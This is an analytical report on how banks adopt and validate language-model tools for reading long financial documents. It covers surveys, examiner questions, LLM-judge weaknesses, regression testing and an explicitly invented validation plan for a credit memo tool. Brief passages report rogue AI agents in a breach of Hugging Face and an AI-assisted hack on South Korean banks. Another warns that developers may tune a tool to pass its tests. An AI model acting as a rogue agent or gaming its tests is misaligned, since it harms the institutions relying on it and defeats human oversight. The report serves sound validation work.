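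The second row comes from the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) with contributors from the Bank for International Settlements, the World Bank and others. Cambridge Judge Business School's summary, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, reports that four in five firms are deploying AI "at some level", which does not separate pilots from production. A bank where five analysts tried a tool for a month could count the same as one that runs every loan file through it. The summary also describes a "deep execution gap" between early experiments and use across a whole institution. Most uses are in back-office work such as software engineering and data management. In large institutions, 76% of respondents find it hard to measure the value of their AI.

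Smarsh's survey is the closest of the three to document work, but the company sells software for archiving and monitoring business communications, so it has an interest in finding that staff use AI faster than their employers can supervise it. *UK finance staff use generative AI daily, survey finds* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that respondents said they use the technology in "50% of reporting tasks", 49% of call notes and summaries, and 40% of client communications. These figures are probably shares of respondents, not of tasks, because few employees could estimate what fraction of the industry's reports involve AI. If so, the 50% would include anyone who had once asked a chatbot to tidy a paragraph of a report.

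None of these figures measures the reading of long documents separately. The British survey groups systems by business area. Operations and IT account for about 31% of systems, and no other area accounts for more than 11%. A tool that drafts credit memos could be counted under lending, risk or general productivity, depending on who filled in the survey.

#### Agents

The British survey separates systems in use from planned ones more clearly for agents. Only 105 of the 196 firms completed the full questionnaire, which contained the questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. If none of the other 91 firms used agents, the share among all respondents would be about 43%, so the 80% figure is not a reliable estimate for the industry.

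Most agents advise people rather than act alone. Of the firms, 80% use agents for decision support, 46% let them carry out actions within set rules, and only 2% (about two firms) let them start and complete actions with little human involvement. For automated customer communication, 16% of the firms already use agents, and 34% either use or plan to use them. No more than 9% use or plan to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

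By these definitions, Calder's memo tool would be decision support, the common and apparently cautious category, even though it shapes a $150 million decision.

### What firms report about validation

DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full British survey have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and about half reported periodic reviews. A firm without monitoring would have no routine way to notice that a vendor's update had made its tool worse at reading tables.

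In the survey, 54% of respondents reported difficulty applying model-risk principles to vendor models, the most common governance difficulty, and 49% reported difficulty overseeing systems that third parties provide or materially influence. Outside suppliers provide 39% of reported systems, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of the systems that firms rate as highly material, up from 35%.

Part of the difficulty is that firms know much less about systems they did not build. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their internal systems and 24% of their third-party ones, while 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. At least some firms had both deep knowledge of third-party systems and vendor assurance, since those two figures total more than 100%. Vendor assurance is useful, but it covers the vendor's tests on its own documents. That would not be enough for a bank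 covered by SS1/23, but many of the firms surveyed are insurers or investment firms outside it, so the 81% is not the share of firms that fall short.

The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a reply to a parliamentary committee, lists the growing use of third-party models and data among the concerns firms had raised in feedback before the survey. The Bank also said it intended to build on its model-risk principles in 2026.

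A newer British regime for critical suppliers oversees resilience, such as whether a service stays available, so it does not fill this gap. A language model can misread covenants even if it is available all year. The Treasury has designated Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft under the regime, and regulators were due to start overseeing them in July 2026. It has not designated OpenAI or Anthropic, although banks can reach some of their models through the cloud companies.

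#### Inventories and ratings

Surveys of this kind depend on each firm knowing which systems it has and how staff use them. A general-purpose assistant may appear in an inventory as one system even if staff use it to extract information in one department and recommend investments in another. So a firm that truthfully reports ten systems may have hundreds of uses, most of them unvalidated. The undercounting is worse for tools the firm never approved. American Banker's opinion article on the April guidance asks whether banks can produce an auditable list that includes browser extensions and personal accounts on work devices.

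Firms rated about 7% of their systems as highly material in 2026, down from 16% in 2024, but the number of such systems rose, so the total number reported must have more than doubled. Either many new minor tools or lenient ratings could explain the lower share. The PRA had found a year earlier that some firms' inventories gave AI models a lower complexity rating than the firms' own policies allowed. Complexity and materiality are separate ratings, but for both, the survey records firms' own judgments without testing them.

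The surveys contain little information about who does the validation. The best evidence is still Risk.net's canvass, but it covered only 13 banks, and large banks with established validation departments are the most likely to be able to answer.

### What examiners ask

On 12 June 2026, Reuters reported that American bank examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. The full report, published in the Daily Record as *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), is based on three unnamed people familiar with the matter. The OCC did not respond to a request for comment, and the Federal Reserve declined to comment.

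According to these sources, examiners from the two agencies ask banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks on customers and sanctions screening. They also want to know:

- how the bank chooses and oversees vendors, and whether the vendors' own subcontractors meet the bank's standards
- what client data a system can reach, and whether it could infer data it has no permission to see
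- what limits the bank has placed on the system's behaviour, and which people oversee it
- whether the bank can shut the system down with a "kill switch", and who has the authority to do so
- what the bank would do if the system failed or the vendor suffered a breach

Examiners ask these questions in writing and in conversation. One source said AI comes up in every examination, but a single source is weak evidence for a claim about thousands of banks. So far, the agencies are only gathering information and are not prescribing particular controls.

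PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) quotes a May 2025 Government Accountability Office report, which found that some financial regulators had already conducted examinations focused on AI. Questions about AI seem to have since moved into ordinary examinations.

The sources also said that the agencies rely on existing frameworks, including model risk management, to assess how banks handle AI. Two months earlier, the same agencies had excluded generative AI from their model-risk guidance. A bank that had stopped applying model-risk methods to its language models because of footnote 3 might therefore have had to explain that choice to an examiner. In a speech in May, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve had said that "we should assess whether our supervisory guidance is fit for the future".

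None of the reported questions is about how often a system is wrong. Calder's bank could answer them all well without ever having tested whether its memo tool picks up a settlement. It could name the vendor, list the data the tool can reach, name the credit officer who approves each memo and demonstrate the kill switch. A kill switch is useful when a system visibly malfunctions, but nobody has a reason to press it when a memo is fluent and its recommendation is wrong. The questions may have gone further since then, because the OCC's November framework for examiners includes testing, and state examiners have had their own playbook since September.

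By October regulators had shifted their emphasis towards security. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that three top American regulators were asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology, use AI agents in cyber defence, and can control increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors, including the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. These priorities are reasonable, but they leave examiners less time to check the accuracy of credit memos.

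Examination findings would be better evidence than surveys, since examiners can inspect files and test what a bank tells them. However, American examination reports are confidential, and outsiders see mainly the cases that end in public enforcement. A low number of findings would also be hard to interpret at present, because the recent policies that Law360 describes set a higher threshold for criticising banks. Examiners would therefore make fewer criticisms even if banks' practices stayed the same.

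British evidence is a little more open. The FCA has published examples of good practice and "areas for improvement", which LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), carrying a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes as help with applying existing rules to AI. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings of a crackdown on failings that the FCA has detected at more than 200 financial companies. The lawyers have a commercial interest in predicting enforcement because they sell advice on how to avoid it. The count also doesn't show how many companies had errors in their documents, since a "failing in the use of AI" can be a missing policy as easily as a wrong figure in a client's report.

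### Incidents

An incident is informative about document work if a language model's error reached a financial document, a client or a regulator, and someone has established which check missed it. The events behind the supervisors' alarm in October were security incidents, which do not show whether a model reads a 10-K correctly. Anand and colleagues describe a hack on South Korean banks in which, according to the security company CrowdStrike, a person in China probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent together with Anthropic's Claude Code. They also mention a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which is not a financial institution, involving rogue agents developed by OpenAI.

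Lawsuits are not a good measure of document errors either. The American Banker article cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Few people used generative AI in 2021, so the starting number must have been small. The count is also not limited to finance, and it would include copyright claims against developers as well as claims over bad lending decisions.

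#### Why document errors stay out of sight

A cyberattack on a bank is much more likely to become known than an error in a model-written memo. Federal rules require an American bank to notify its regulator of a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours. A memo that omits a settlement would not normally qualify, because the system worked and nobody broke into it. The bank has no general duty to publish the error either.

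The bank may not recognise the error. Suppose the memo on Calder recommends renewal, the credit officer approves it, and Calder breaks its covenant nine months later. The bank will probably waive the breach for a fee or renegotiate the limit, as lenders often do. It suffers no loss, so it has little reason to reopen the memo. If Calder defaults two years later, reviewers will look first at falling sales, management and the economy. To trace the decision to the language model, someone would have to retrieve the original prompt, the draft and the model version, and then show that a competent analyst would have recommended something else.

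Errors that a reviewer catches leave even less trace. If the credit officer notices the missing settlement and corrects the draft without recording the correction, the bank avoids an incident but loses evidence about the tool. Public cases therefore over-represent errors that were embarrassing, easy to attribute and visible to outsiders, such as an invented citation in a published report. A judgment that gives too little weight to a disclosed fact has none of these features. The number of document errors that reach the news is a poor guide to how often they happen.

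Disputes over money might bring some incidents into the open. According to the American Banker article, vendor contracts cap the vendor's liability at 12 months of fees. If Calder's bank paid $300,000 a year for its tool and lost $1.5 million because of a missed breach, it could recover at most a fifth of the loss from the vendor. The cap gives a bank less reason to sue, so a court is less likely to examine what went wrong. The article also warns that insurers may now exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. This has limited relevance to lending, because those policies mainly cover injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, and don't usually cover losses from bad loans.

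#### Published error rates

Calculating an error rate from incidents requires knowing how many documents the system processed and what share of its errors were discovered. Ten known errors in a year would mean a rate of 1% if the system had processed 1,000 documents, and 0.001% if it had processed a million. If only one error in 20 was discovered, both rates would be 20 times as high. The surveys count firms and systems, not outputs, so they cannot supply either number.

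Voboril's study at Erste Bank comes closer because it reports results on a lender's own loan applications. The prototype caught 11 of 13 known exceptions, or 85%, but with so few exceptions the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 98%. The result is also not an error rate for ordinary files in daily use, because Voboril tested a prototype on applications already known to contain exceptions. A bank with a live system could produce such a rate by having analysts independently redo a random sample of its files each month and publishing how many were checked and how many were wrong.

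## How institutions validate these systems, and which checks catch long-document failures

Error rates for live systems are rarely public, so a bank has to gather its own evidence before relying on a tool. Consultants and bank staff have published schemes for gathering it, and several institutions have described how they tested a particular system. These schemes are broad, but most of the checks they recommend would not reveal that a model had found Calder's settlement but not used it.

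### Published validation schemes

Payzun and colleagues divide the work into five areas, which they call pillars. The right-hand column applies each one to Calder's memo tool.

| Pillar | What validators examine | Evidence the bank might collect |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Test files and any document store the tool searches | A count of how many borrowers send scanned accounts and how many test files are scans |
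| Model design | Whether the model, search method and instructions suit the task | A written reason for giving the tool whole documents instead of selected passages |
| Performance | Correctness, grounding, completeness and robustness | Results by file length, with every missed covenant breach listed separately |
| Use and governance | Permitted uses, human oversight, version records and rules for retesting | The name of the tool's owner and a list of approved tasks |
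| Implementation | Speed, security, logs and behaviour when a component fails | Proof that the tool stops if the credit agreement does not upload |

Payzun and colleagues expect the evidence on data, performance and implementation to be mainly numerical, and the evidence on design and governance to be mainly expert judgment. The combined evidence supports approval, conditional approval or rejection. Conditional approval suits language models well because a bank can approve a tool for extracting figures but not for making recommendations. Payzun and colleagues do not specify who makes the decision or what results would justify it.

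*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written by Wells Fargo staff, sets out responsibilities more clearly. Before development begins, several independent groups assess the system's risk rating, which depends on how much the business relies on the output, how serious an error would be, how complex the design is and whether the necessary controls are feasible. The developers then test the system. Validators from outside the development team challenge those results, run their own tests, check the controls and the monitoring plan, and decide whether to approve the system for implementation. They also review the monitoring results periodically after launch.

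The scheme follows SR 11-7, which American regulators have since replaced with guidance that excludes generative AI, so a bank that uses the scheme now does so by choice. To assess conceptual soundness, validators review published research on the underlying model, the quality of the test labels, and the reasons for the chosen instructions and settings. They also compare the system with a simpler one, which for a summarising tool could be software that copies important sentences from the source. If copying works nearly as well, the bank has little reason to accept the added risk of generated text.

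For outcomes analysis, Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe three automated ways to look for hallucinations. One uses a separate model to judge whether the source contradicts a statement in the output. Another generates the output several times and treats inconsistency as a warning. The last turns the facts in the output into questions, has a model answer them independently and compares the answers. All three start from what the output contains, so they would miss a settlement that the memo omits. Generating the memo several times would not reveal the omission if the tool gave the settlement no weight every time.

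### How institutions tested particular systems

The German central bank study has the most complete published validation design. Hamotskyi and colleagues scored the final decision on each bond, the result for each criterion and the extracted values, using 145 test prospectuses that two people had annotated. On the final decision, the better model had 91% precision and 82% recall. The researchers call this profile conservative, but about one in eleven of the bonds the model accepted was ineligible.

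At Erste Bank, Voboril tested the conversion of lending policy into rules by running it five times. Each run produced 34 to 36 rules, and all 16 that an expert considered critical appeared every time. Staff can read and correct the rules before the tool applies them to a loan, which makes this step much easier to validate than a memo.

Researchers tested *LAVA*, a system for checking Canadian mortgage documents, one rule at a time on about 1,000 scanned files. Experts supplied the correct results, and business staff audited a further part of the output by hand. The researchers gave the system each document's type (*LAVA*, 2026), so a bank would have to test separately whether the system can identify the type itself.

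More than 800 analysts use the corporate credit search system described in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026). Senior credit analysts chose the test material and labelled the relevant passages. The documents are confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Review time reportedly fell from several hours to about three minutes, which suggests that an analyst who uses the system is unlikely to read the whole document as a check.

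These systems find, extract or check information, and none of the published tests measures whether a disclosure changes a lending recommendation. Calder's bank could copy much of their design for the figures in its memo but would need a different one for the last paragraph.

### Language models as judges

Experts can grade a few hundred memos but not every memo from every version of a tool, so many validators use an LLM judge. The judge receives the output, grading rules and usually a reference answer or source passage, and returns a score with a reason.

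The grading rules determine much of the result. The judge in the central bank study accepted "bond" as a match for "bearer bond" because its instructions treated subtypes of an instrument as equivalent. That rule was sensible for identifying the type of security a prospectus described, but an equally generous rule in a covenant check might accept "net debt" for "total debt", which could hide a breach.

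Payzun and colleagues list 19 weaknesses of LLM judges. The following matter most for credit memos.

| Weakness | Possible effect on the grading of Calder's memo | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The judge prefers whichever of two memos it reads first | Grade each pair in both orders |
| Length | A long memo without the settlement beats a short one that includes it | Grade against a list of required facts |
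| Apparent authority | Page references raise the score even when the pages are wrong | Verify citations separately |
| Family preference | The judge favours output from its own developer's models | Use judges from different developers |
| Shared blind spots | Two judges accept the same wrong definition of EBITDA | Have experts check some unanimous grades |
| Shifting scale | A new judge version gives higher scores to the same memos | Fix the version and regrade a set that experts have scored |

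*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) gives a good example of how to check a judge model. Claude Sonnet 5 regraded 3,000 answers from financial models without seeing the grades from DeepSeek, the main judge, and the two agreed on 91.6%. One of the researchers then graded all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements. When the two groups were weighted by how common they were, DeepSeek's grades matched the researcher's on 91.4% of answers, and Claude's matched the researcher's on 90.0%.

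The two judges were almost equally accurate, but DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the human accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the human rejected. Using Claude raised the models' scores by 4 to 15 points but didn't change which model scored higher in the significant comparisons. A bank could therefore have used either judge to compare two versions of its tool, but if it had set a pass mark of 85%, it could have approved or rejected the same tool depending on the judge.

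A bank can also fit its grading instructions too closely to the examples it used to write them. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers refined the instructions for a language-model judge on 540 outputs they had labelled themselves. They measured agreement with their labels on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. DeepSeek scored 0.555 on those outputs but 0.350 on 108 others, so using only the first set would have led the researchers to overestimate how well it graded. Kimi stayed at 0.71, and the researchers made it the main judge.

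Adding judges helps less if they share a developer or if nobody examines their disagreements. Ahuja's main judge was one of the four models being tested, so the study added two more judges, one from Google and one from the main judge's developer that was not being tested. The average correlation between judges was only 0.43 to 0.54, depending on which quality they were grading. Payzun and colleagues recommend sending an output to an expert when judges strongly disagree, because averaging a 5 and a 1 hides the reason for the difference.

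Published claims that experts have validated a judge need careful reading. For *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), three finance professionals reviewed a tenth of a judge's grades. The kappa values, which ranged from 0.64 to 0.84, measure how well the professionals agreed with one another, and they could have agreed that many of the grades were wrong. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) compared judges more directly with eight experts, at least two per report, and chose GPT-5 because its comparisons between pairs of reports matched the experts' most often. That supports using GPT-5 to rank reports but not to decide whether a particular report is good enough.

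Even an accurate judge measures rare errors poorly. Suppose 1% of memos omit something serious, and the judge catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 8% of the good ones. It flags about 8.8% of memos, and only about one flag in ten is correct. The bank can use the flags to decide which memos an expert reads next, but it cannot report 8.8% as the error rate.

### Retesting when the vendor changes the model

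Software teams use regression tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. For a language model, the bank keeps a fixed set of files and runs the old and new versions of the model on all of them. Payzun and colleagues would also run this test after a change to the tools or safety filters.

The bank should compare the old and new versions file by file, because a higher total can hide new errors. Suppose the old version handles 380 of 400 files correctly and the new one handles 384. The new version may have fixed 18 files and broken 14 others. If it now misses a covenant breach in three of those 14, the bank has a good reason to reject the update despite the higher score.

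To find the cause, validators can replay the failed files while holding one component constant. If the new model works when it receives the passages the old system used, the fault probably lies in the search or in how the two components interact. The bank can then run the new version in "shadow mode", where it processes live files but staff see only the old version's output. After that, the bank can release the new version to a small group of users. These steps require access to both versions for some weeks, which the bank has to secure in the vendor contract.

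Vendors may also change a model without notice. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest sending the same requests repeatedly and comparing the distribution of answers with an earlier one. If the tool recommended renewal in 90 of 100 runs in January, chance could easily produce 82 or 98 in June, so an alarm set to go off at a two-point change would often be false. The bank should compare each month with the original results as well as with the previous month. Otherwise a drift of two points a month could continue all year without any monthly change looking unusual.

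The software that scores the answers must also stay the same, because a change in its scoring rule could look like a change in the model. In one of Garcia-Lorite and Merino's tests, a borrower was medium risk under the stated rules, but some responses opened with "High risk" and gave the correct rating a few lines later. Scoring only the opening made that wording look unreliable, while scoring the full response showed it was 100% correct.

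### Which checks catch which failures

The tool can fail on long documents in three ways that need separate attention. It can miss a passage, combine correct facts wrongly, or find a fact that has no effect on its recommendation. The table covers six common checks, plus passage removal, which Liu and Liu used to measure a passage's influence.

| Check | Missed passage | Wrong combination of facts | Fact found but ignored |
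|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Partly | Partly | No |
| Find-the-sentence test | Yes, for facts the test asks about | No | No |
| Citation check | No | Sometimes | No |
| Human review | If the reviewer reads the source | If the reviewer repeats the calculation | If the reviewer decides before reading the memo |
| Vendor attestation | No | No | No |
| Production monitoring | If staff reread a sample of files | If staff or software recalculate | Rarely |
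| Passage removal | Yes, together with a direct question | Partly | Yes |

A public benchmark can show whether a model misses relevant passages only if the model has to search or read the full document. SECQUE supplies the relevant pages, so it can't test this. Fin-RATE tests whether a model can combine information across companies and years, but not whether it can combine a covenant with a borrower's accounts. None of the financial benchmarks described earlier tests for ignored facts.

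In a find-the-sentence test, a validator plants a sentence in a long document and asks the model to find it. This detects poor retrieval, although a planted sentence is often easier to find than a real figure surrounded by similar ones. The test doesn't check whether the model can combine information from several places. A pass can also wrongly suggest that the information influences the model's judgment. Liu and Liu's main model would have passed at 128,000 tokens, even though the disclosure had no measurable effect on its judgment at that length.

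Citation checks start from the statements in the memo, so they cannot reveal a passage the memo omits. When the memo combines figures wrongly, each figure often still matches its cited page, but a reviewer may catch the error by noticing that the debt and EBITDA come from different years. A correct citation to the settlement shows only that the tool found it.

The errors a human reviewer catches depend on the task the bank sets. A reviewer who reads the 10-K can find a passage the memo left out, and one who recalculates the ratio can find an error in it. It is harder to notice that the model reported a fact but ignored it in the recommendation, because a memo that mentions the settlement and recommends renewal looks like the work of an analyst who considered the risk and accepted it. Reviewers who reach their own decision before opening the memo can compare it with the memo's recommendation,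 though a difference could be honest disagreement rather than a model error.

A vendor attestation is a vendor's statement about its own controls or tests. It can be valuable for security and confidentiality, as at Erste Bank, but a bank cannot use it to detect an error in Calder's memo. If the vendor attaches detailed test results, the bank should assess them as test results, regardless of what the vendor promises in the covering statement.

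Production monitoring usually tracks speed, failures, user complaints and how often staff edit the drafts. Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose also measuring hallucination, with thresholds and a planned response when performance falls. None of these measures reveals that the model missed a passage unless someone rereads the source. Loan outcomes eventually provide some evidence about facts the model ignored, but defaults are rare, take years and have many causes.

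In a passage-removal test, the validator compares the tool's recommendations with and without a disclosure in the document. If the recommendation does not change, the validator asks the tool about the disclosure directly. A wrong answer points to a missed passage, while a correct one suggests that the tool found the fact but gave it no weight. The test catches errors in how the tool combines facts only when those errors keep the recommendation from changing as it should.

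### A validation plan for Calder's bank

The plan below and its results are invented. The bank wants to use its tool to draft renewal memos for listed American companies from a 10-K and a credit agreement. Its lending policy forbids an unconditional renewal if the borrower is likely to break a covenant within a year. This policy lets the validators mark a recommendation as wrong, which they usually cannot do.

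#### Test files

The bank takes public filings from 900 companies and prepares two versions of each file. One contains a disclosure that would cause a covenant breach, and the other replaces it with neutral text of the same length. Staff also remove every other mention of the disclosure from the neutral version. The tool should recommend conditions or refusal for the first version but may recommend renewal for the second. Without the neutral version, a tool that attached conditions to every loan would get a perfect score.

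Ko and colleagues built their test of unanswerable questions on the same principle. They introduced each fault themselves, so they knew the correct response without asking experts to label each case.

The files fall into three groups of 300 by length: up to 100,000 tokens, 100,000 to 200,000, and 200,000 to 400,000. If a file is too short for its group, staff add earlier filings from the same company. In each group, the disclosure is in the first third of 100 files, the middle third of another 100, and the final third of the rest. With only 100 files per position in each group, the plan can detect large effects of position but not small ones.

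One run per version is enough to estimate the average error rate, because new files provide more information than repeated runs on old ones. To measure how often the recommendation changes by chance, the validators run each of 50 files five times, on different days.

#### Pass marks

The bank sets its pass marks before testing, based on the harm each error could do. Every pass mark is an upper limit at 95% confidence and applies to each length group separately.

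| Error | Error rate must be below | Results that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| A breach missed or ignored | 1% | None in 300 files, or one in 475 |
| A key figure from the wrong year or in the wrong unit | 3% | Up to three in 300 |
| Harmless rounding or awkward wording | 10% | Up to 20 in 300 |

#### Results and length limit

| File length in tokens | Described the disclosure correctly when asked | Recommended unconditional renewal despite it | Refused or added conditions without it |
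|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 | 300 of 300 | 0 | 6 |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | 299 of 300 | 24 | 5 |
| 200,000 to 400,000 | 296 of 300 | 141 | 5 |

The tool described more than 98% of the disclosures correctly at every length, so a validator who saw only those results would find little difference between the length groups. The recommendations, however, pass only in the shortest group. Calder's file, at 190,000 tokens, is in the middle group, where the tool ignored or missed the disclosure in 8% of files.

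The developers add a step based on the remedy that worked for Liu and Liu. The tool first answers fixed questions about covenants, settlements, guarantees and debt falling due, and its short answers go directly before the request for a recommendation. The bank tests this version on 475 new files of medium length, because the developers have already seen the old ones. The tool fails on one file, which meets the pass mark. By Garcia-Lorite and Merino's measure of a control's effectiveness, the added step removes about 97% of the failures.

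The extra step could also make the tool overreact, so the validators vary the size of Calder's settlement.

| Settlement | Debt to EBITDA if Calder borrows to pay it | Acceptable recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.90 | Renewal |
| $6 million | 2.96 | Renewal, with a note on the reduced headroom |
| $12 million | 3.02 | Conditions or refusal |
| $30 million | 3.20 | Conditions or refusal, and no more favourable than at $12 million |

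The independent validators recommend conditional approval for files of up to 200,000 tokens, and they sign the approval with the senior credit officer who owns the lending policy. The head of the team that wants the tool cannot approve it alone. Software counts the tokens in each file and sends any file over the limit to an analyst. Staff may not split a file to get under the limit, because nobody has tested the tool on split files.

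#### Triggers for retesting

Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's framework mentions reassessment after material changes without defining them for a tool like this one. The bank therefore writes its own list:

- The vendor changes the model, or the monthly fixed requests produce unusual results.
- The bank changes the instructions, the text-conversion software or the lending policy.
- Staff want to use the tool for private companies, scanned documents or longer files.
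- A reviewer finds a single breach that the memo missed or ignored.

Analysts also redo 25 randomly chosen live files a month without seeing the memo. That makes 300 files a year, but if 2% of borrowers are in breach, only about six of them will show a breach. The bank therefore adds ten files prepared to include a breach to each month's check.

### Objections and alternatives

The plan is expensive. The first round would put roughly 300 million tokens through the tool, and experts would need 450 hours to prepare the files at half an hour each. Validating the judges adds more work. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used three human annotators on each of 1,994 answers to assess 54 judges. This effort would be excessive for a tool that summarises news. But the OCC's examiner framework (2026) suggests "more independent validation" where failure would have worse consequences, so the expense is reasonable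 for a tool that influences $150 million loans. A bank can also cut the cost by a third if it decides at the start not to use the tool on the longest files.

Labelled cases are scarce even at institutions that have the documents. Voboril did not label every flag from the Erste Bank prototype as right or wrong because that would have taken too much expert time. Altering files takes less work, but a paragraph written for a test may be easier to notice than one written by a company's lawyers. Calder's bank should therefore include as many real breaches from its old loan files as it can find, and report the results for those breaches separately.

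The developers could also design the tool around the test. If every disclosure prepared for the test is a settlement or a covenant, a fixed list of questions on those subjects will produce excellent results. The validators need to include some files with risks that are not on the list, such as the loss of a major customer, and should not tell the developers which risks they chose.

Passage removal has a more basic problem outside clear policy breaches, because nobody has established how much a given disclosure should change a recommendation. Institutions can partly address this by giving several credit officers short versions of the same file, with and without the disclosure, and recording how much each officer's estimate of the chance of default changes. If the officers' estimates rise by one to four percentage points, a tool whose estimate changes by 12 points, or not at all, is worth investigating.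 The officers may share the same mistaken habits, so their range is only a reference point.

Using a model for a narrower task avoids much of this work. Chua and colleagues describe Ryt Bank's payment assistant, which extracts five details, such as the recipient and the amount. The customer must then approve, edit or decline the transaction before it goes ahead. Customers already know what the details should be, so they can check them in seconds. Calder's bank could limit its tool to producing a table of figures with page references and leave the recommendation to an analyst. It would then need to test for missed passages and wrong figures but not for influence. The analyst would have to read more of the 10-K, so the tool would save less time.

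Another option is to move calculations into ordinary code. Ko and colleagues found that a model answering 250 financial questions directly gave a wrong number for 18.0% of them. The rate fell to 2.4% when the model received relevant formulas and wrote a program to do the arithmetic. Their stricter system, which uses only approved formulas, is safer with faulty questions but can answer fewer kinds of question. With a library of 50 formula types, it declined 88.9% of the questions that needed any other type, while the program-writing version answered 95.0% of those questions correctly.

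Code can also enforce the lending policy. Once the tool has extracted Calder's debt, EBITDA, settlement and covenant limit, a simple program can calculate the ratio of 3.02 and block any memo that recommends unconditional renewal. If the extraction was right, the model's failure to give the settlement any weight would do no harm in this case. The program would not catch a risk that the bank has no rule for.
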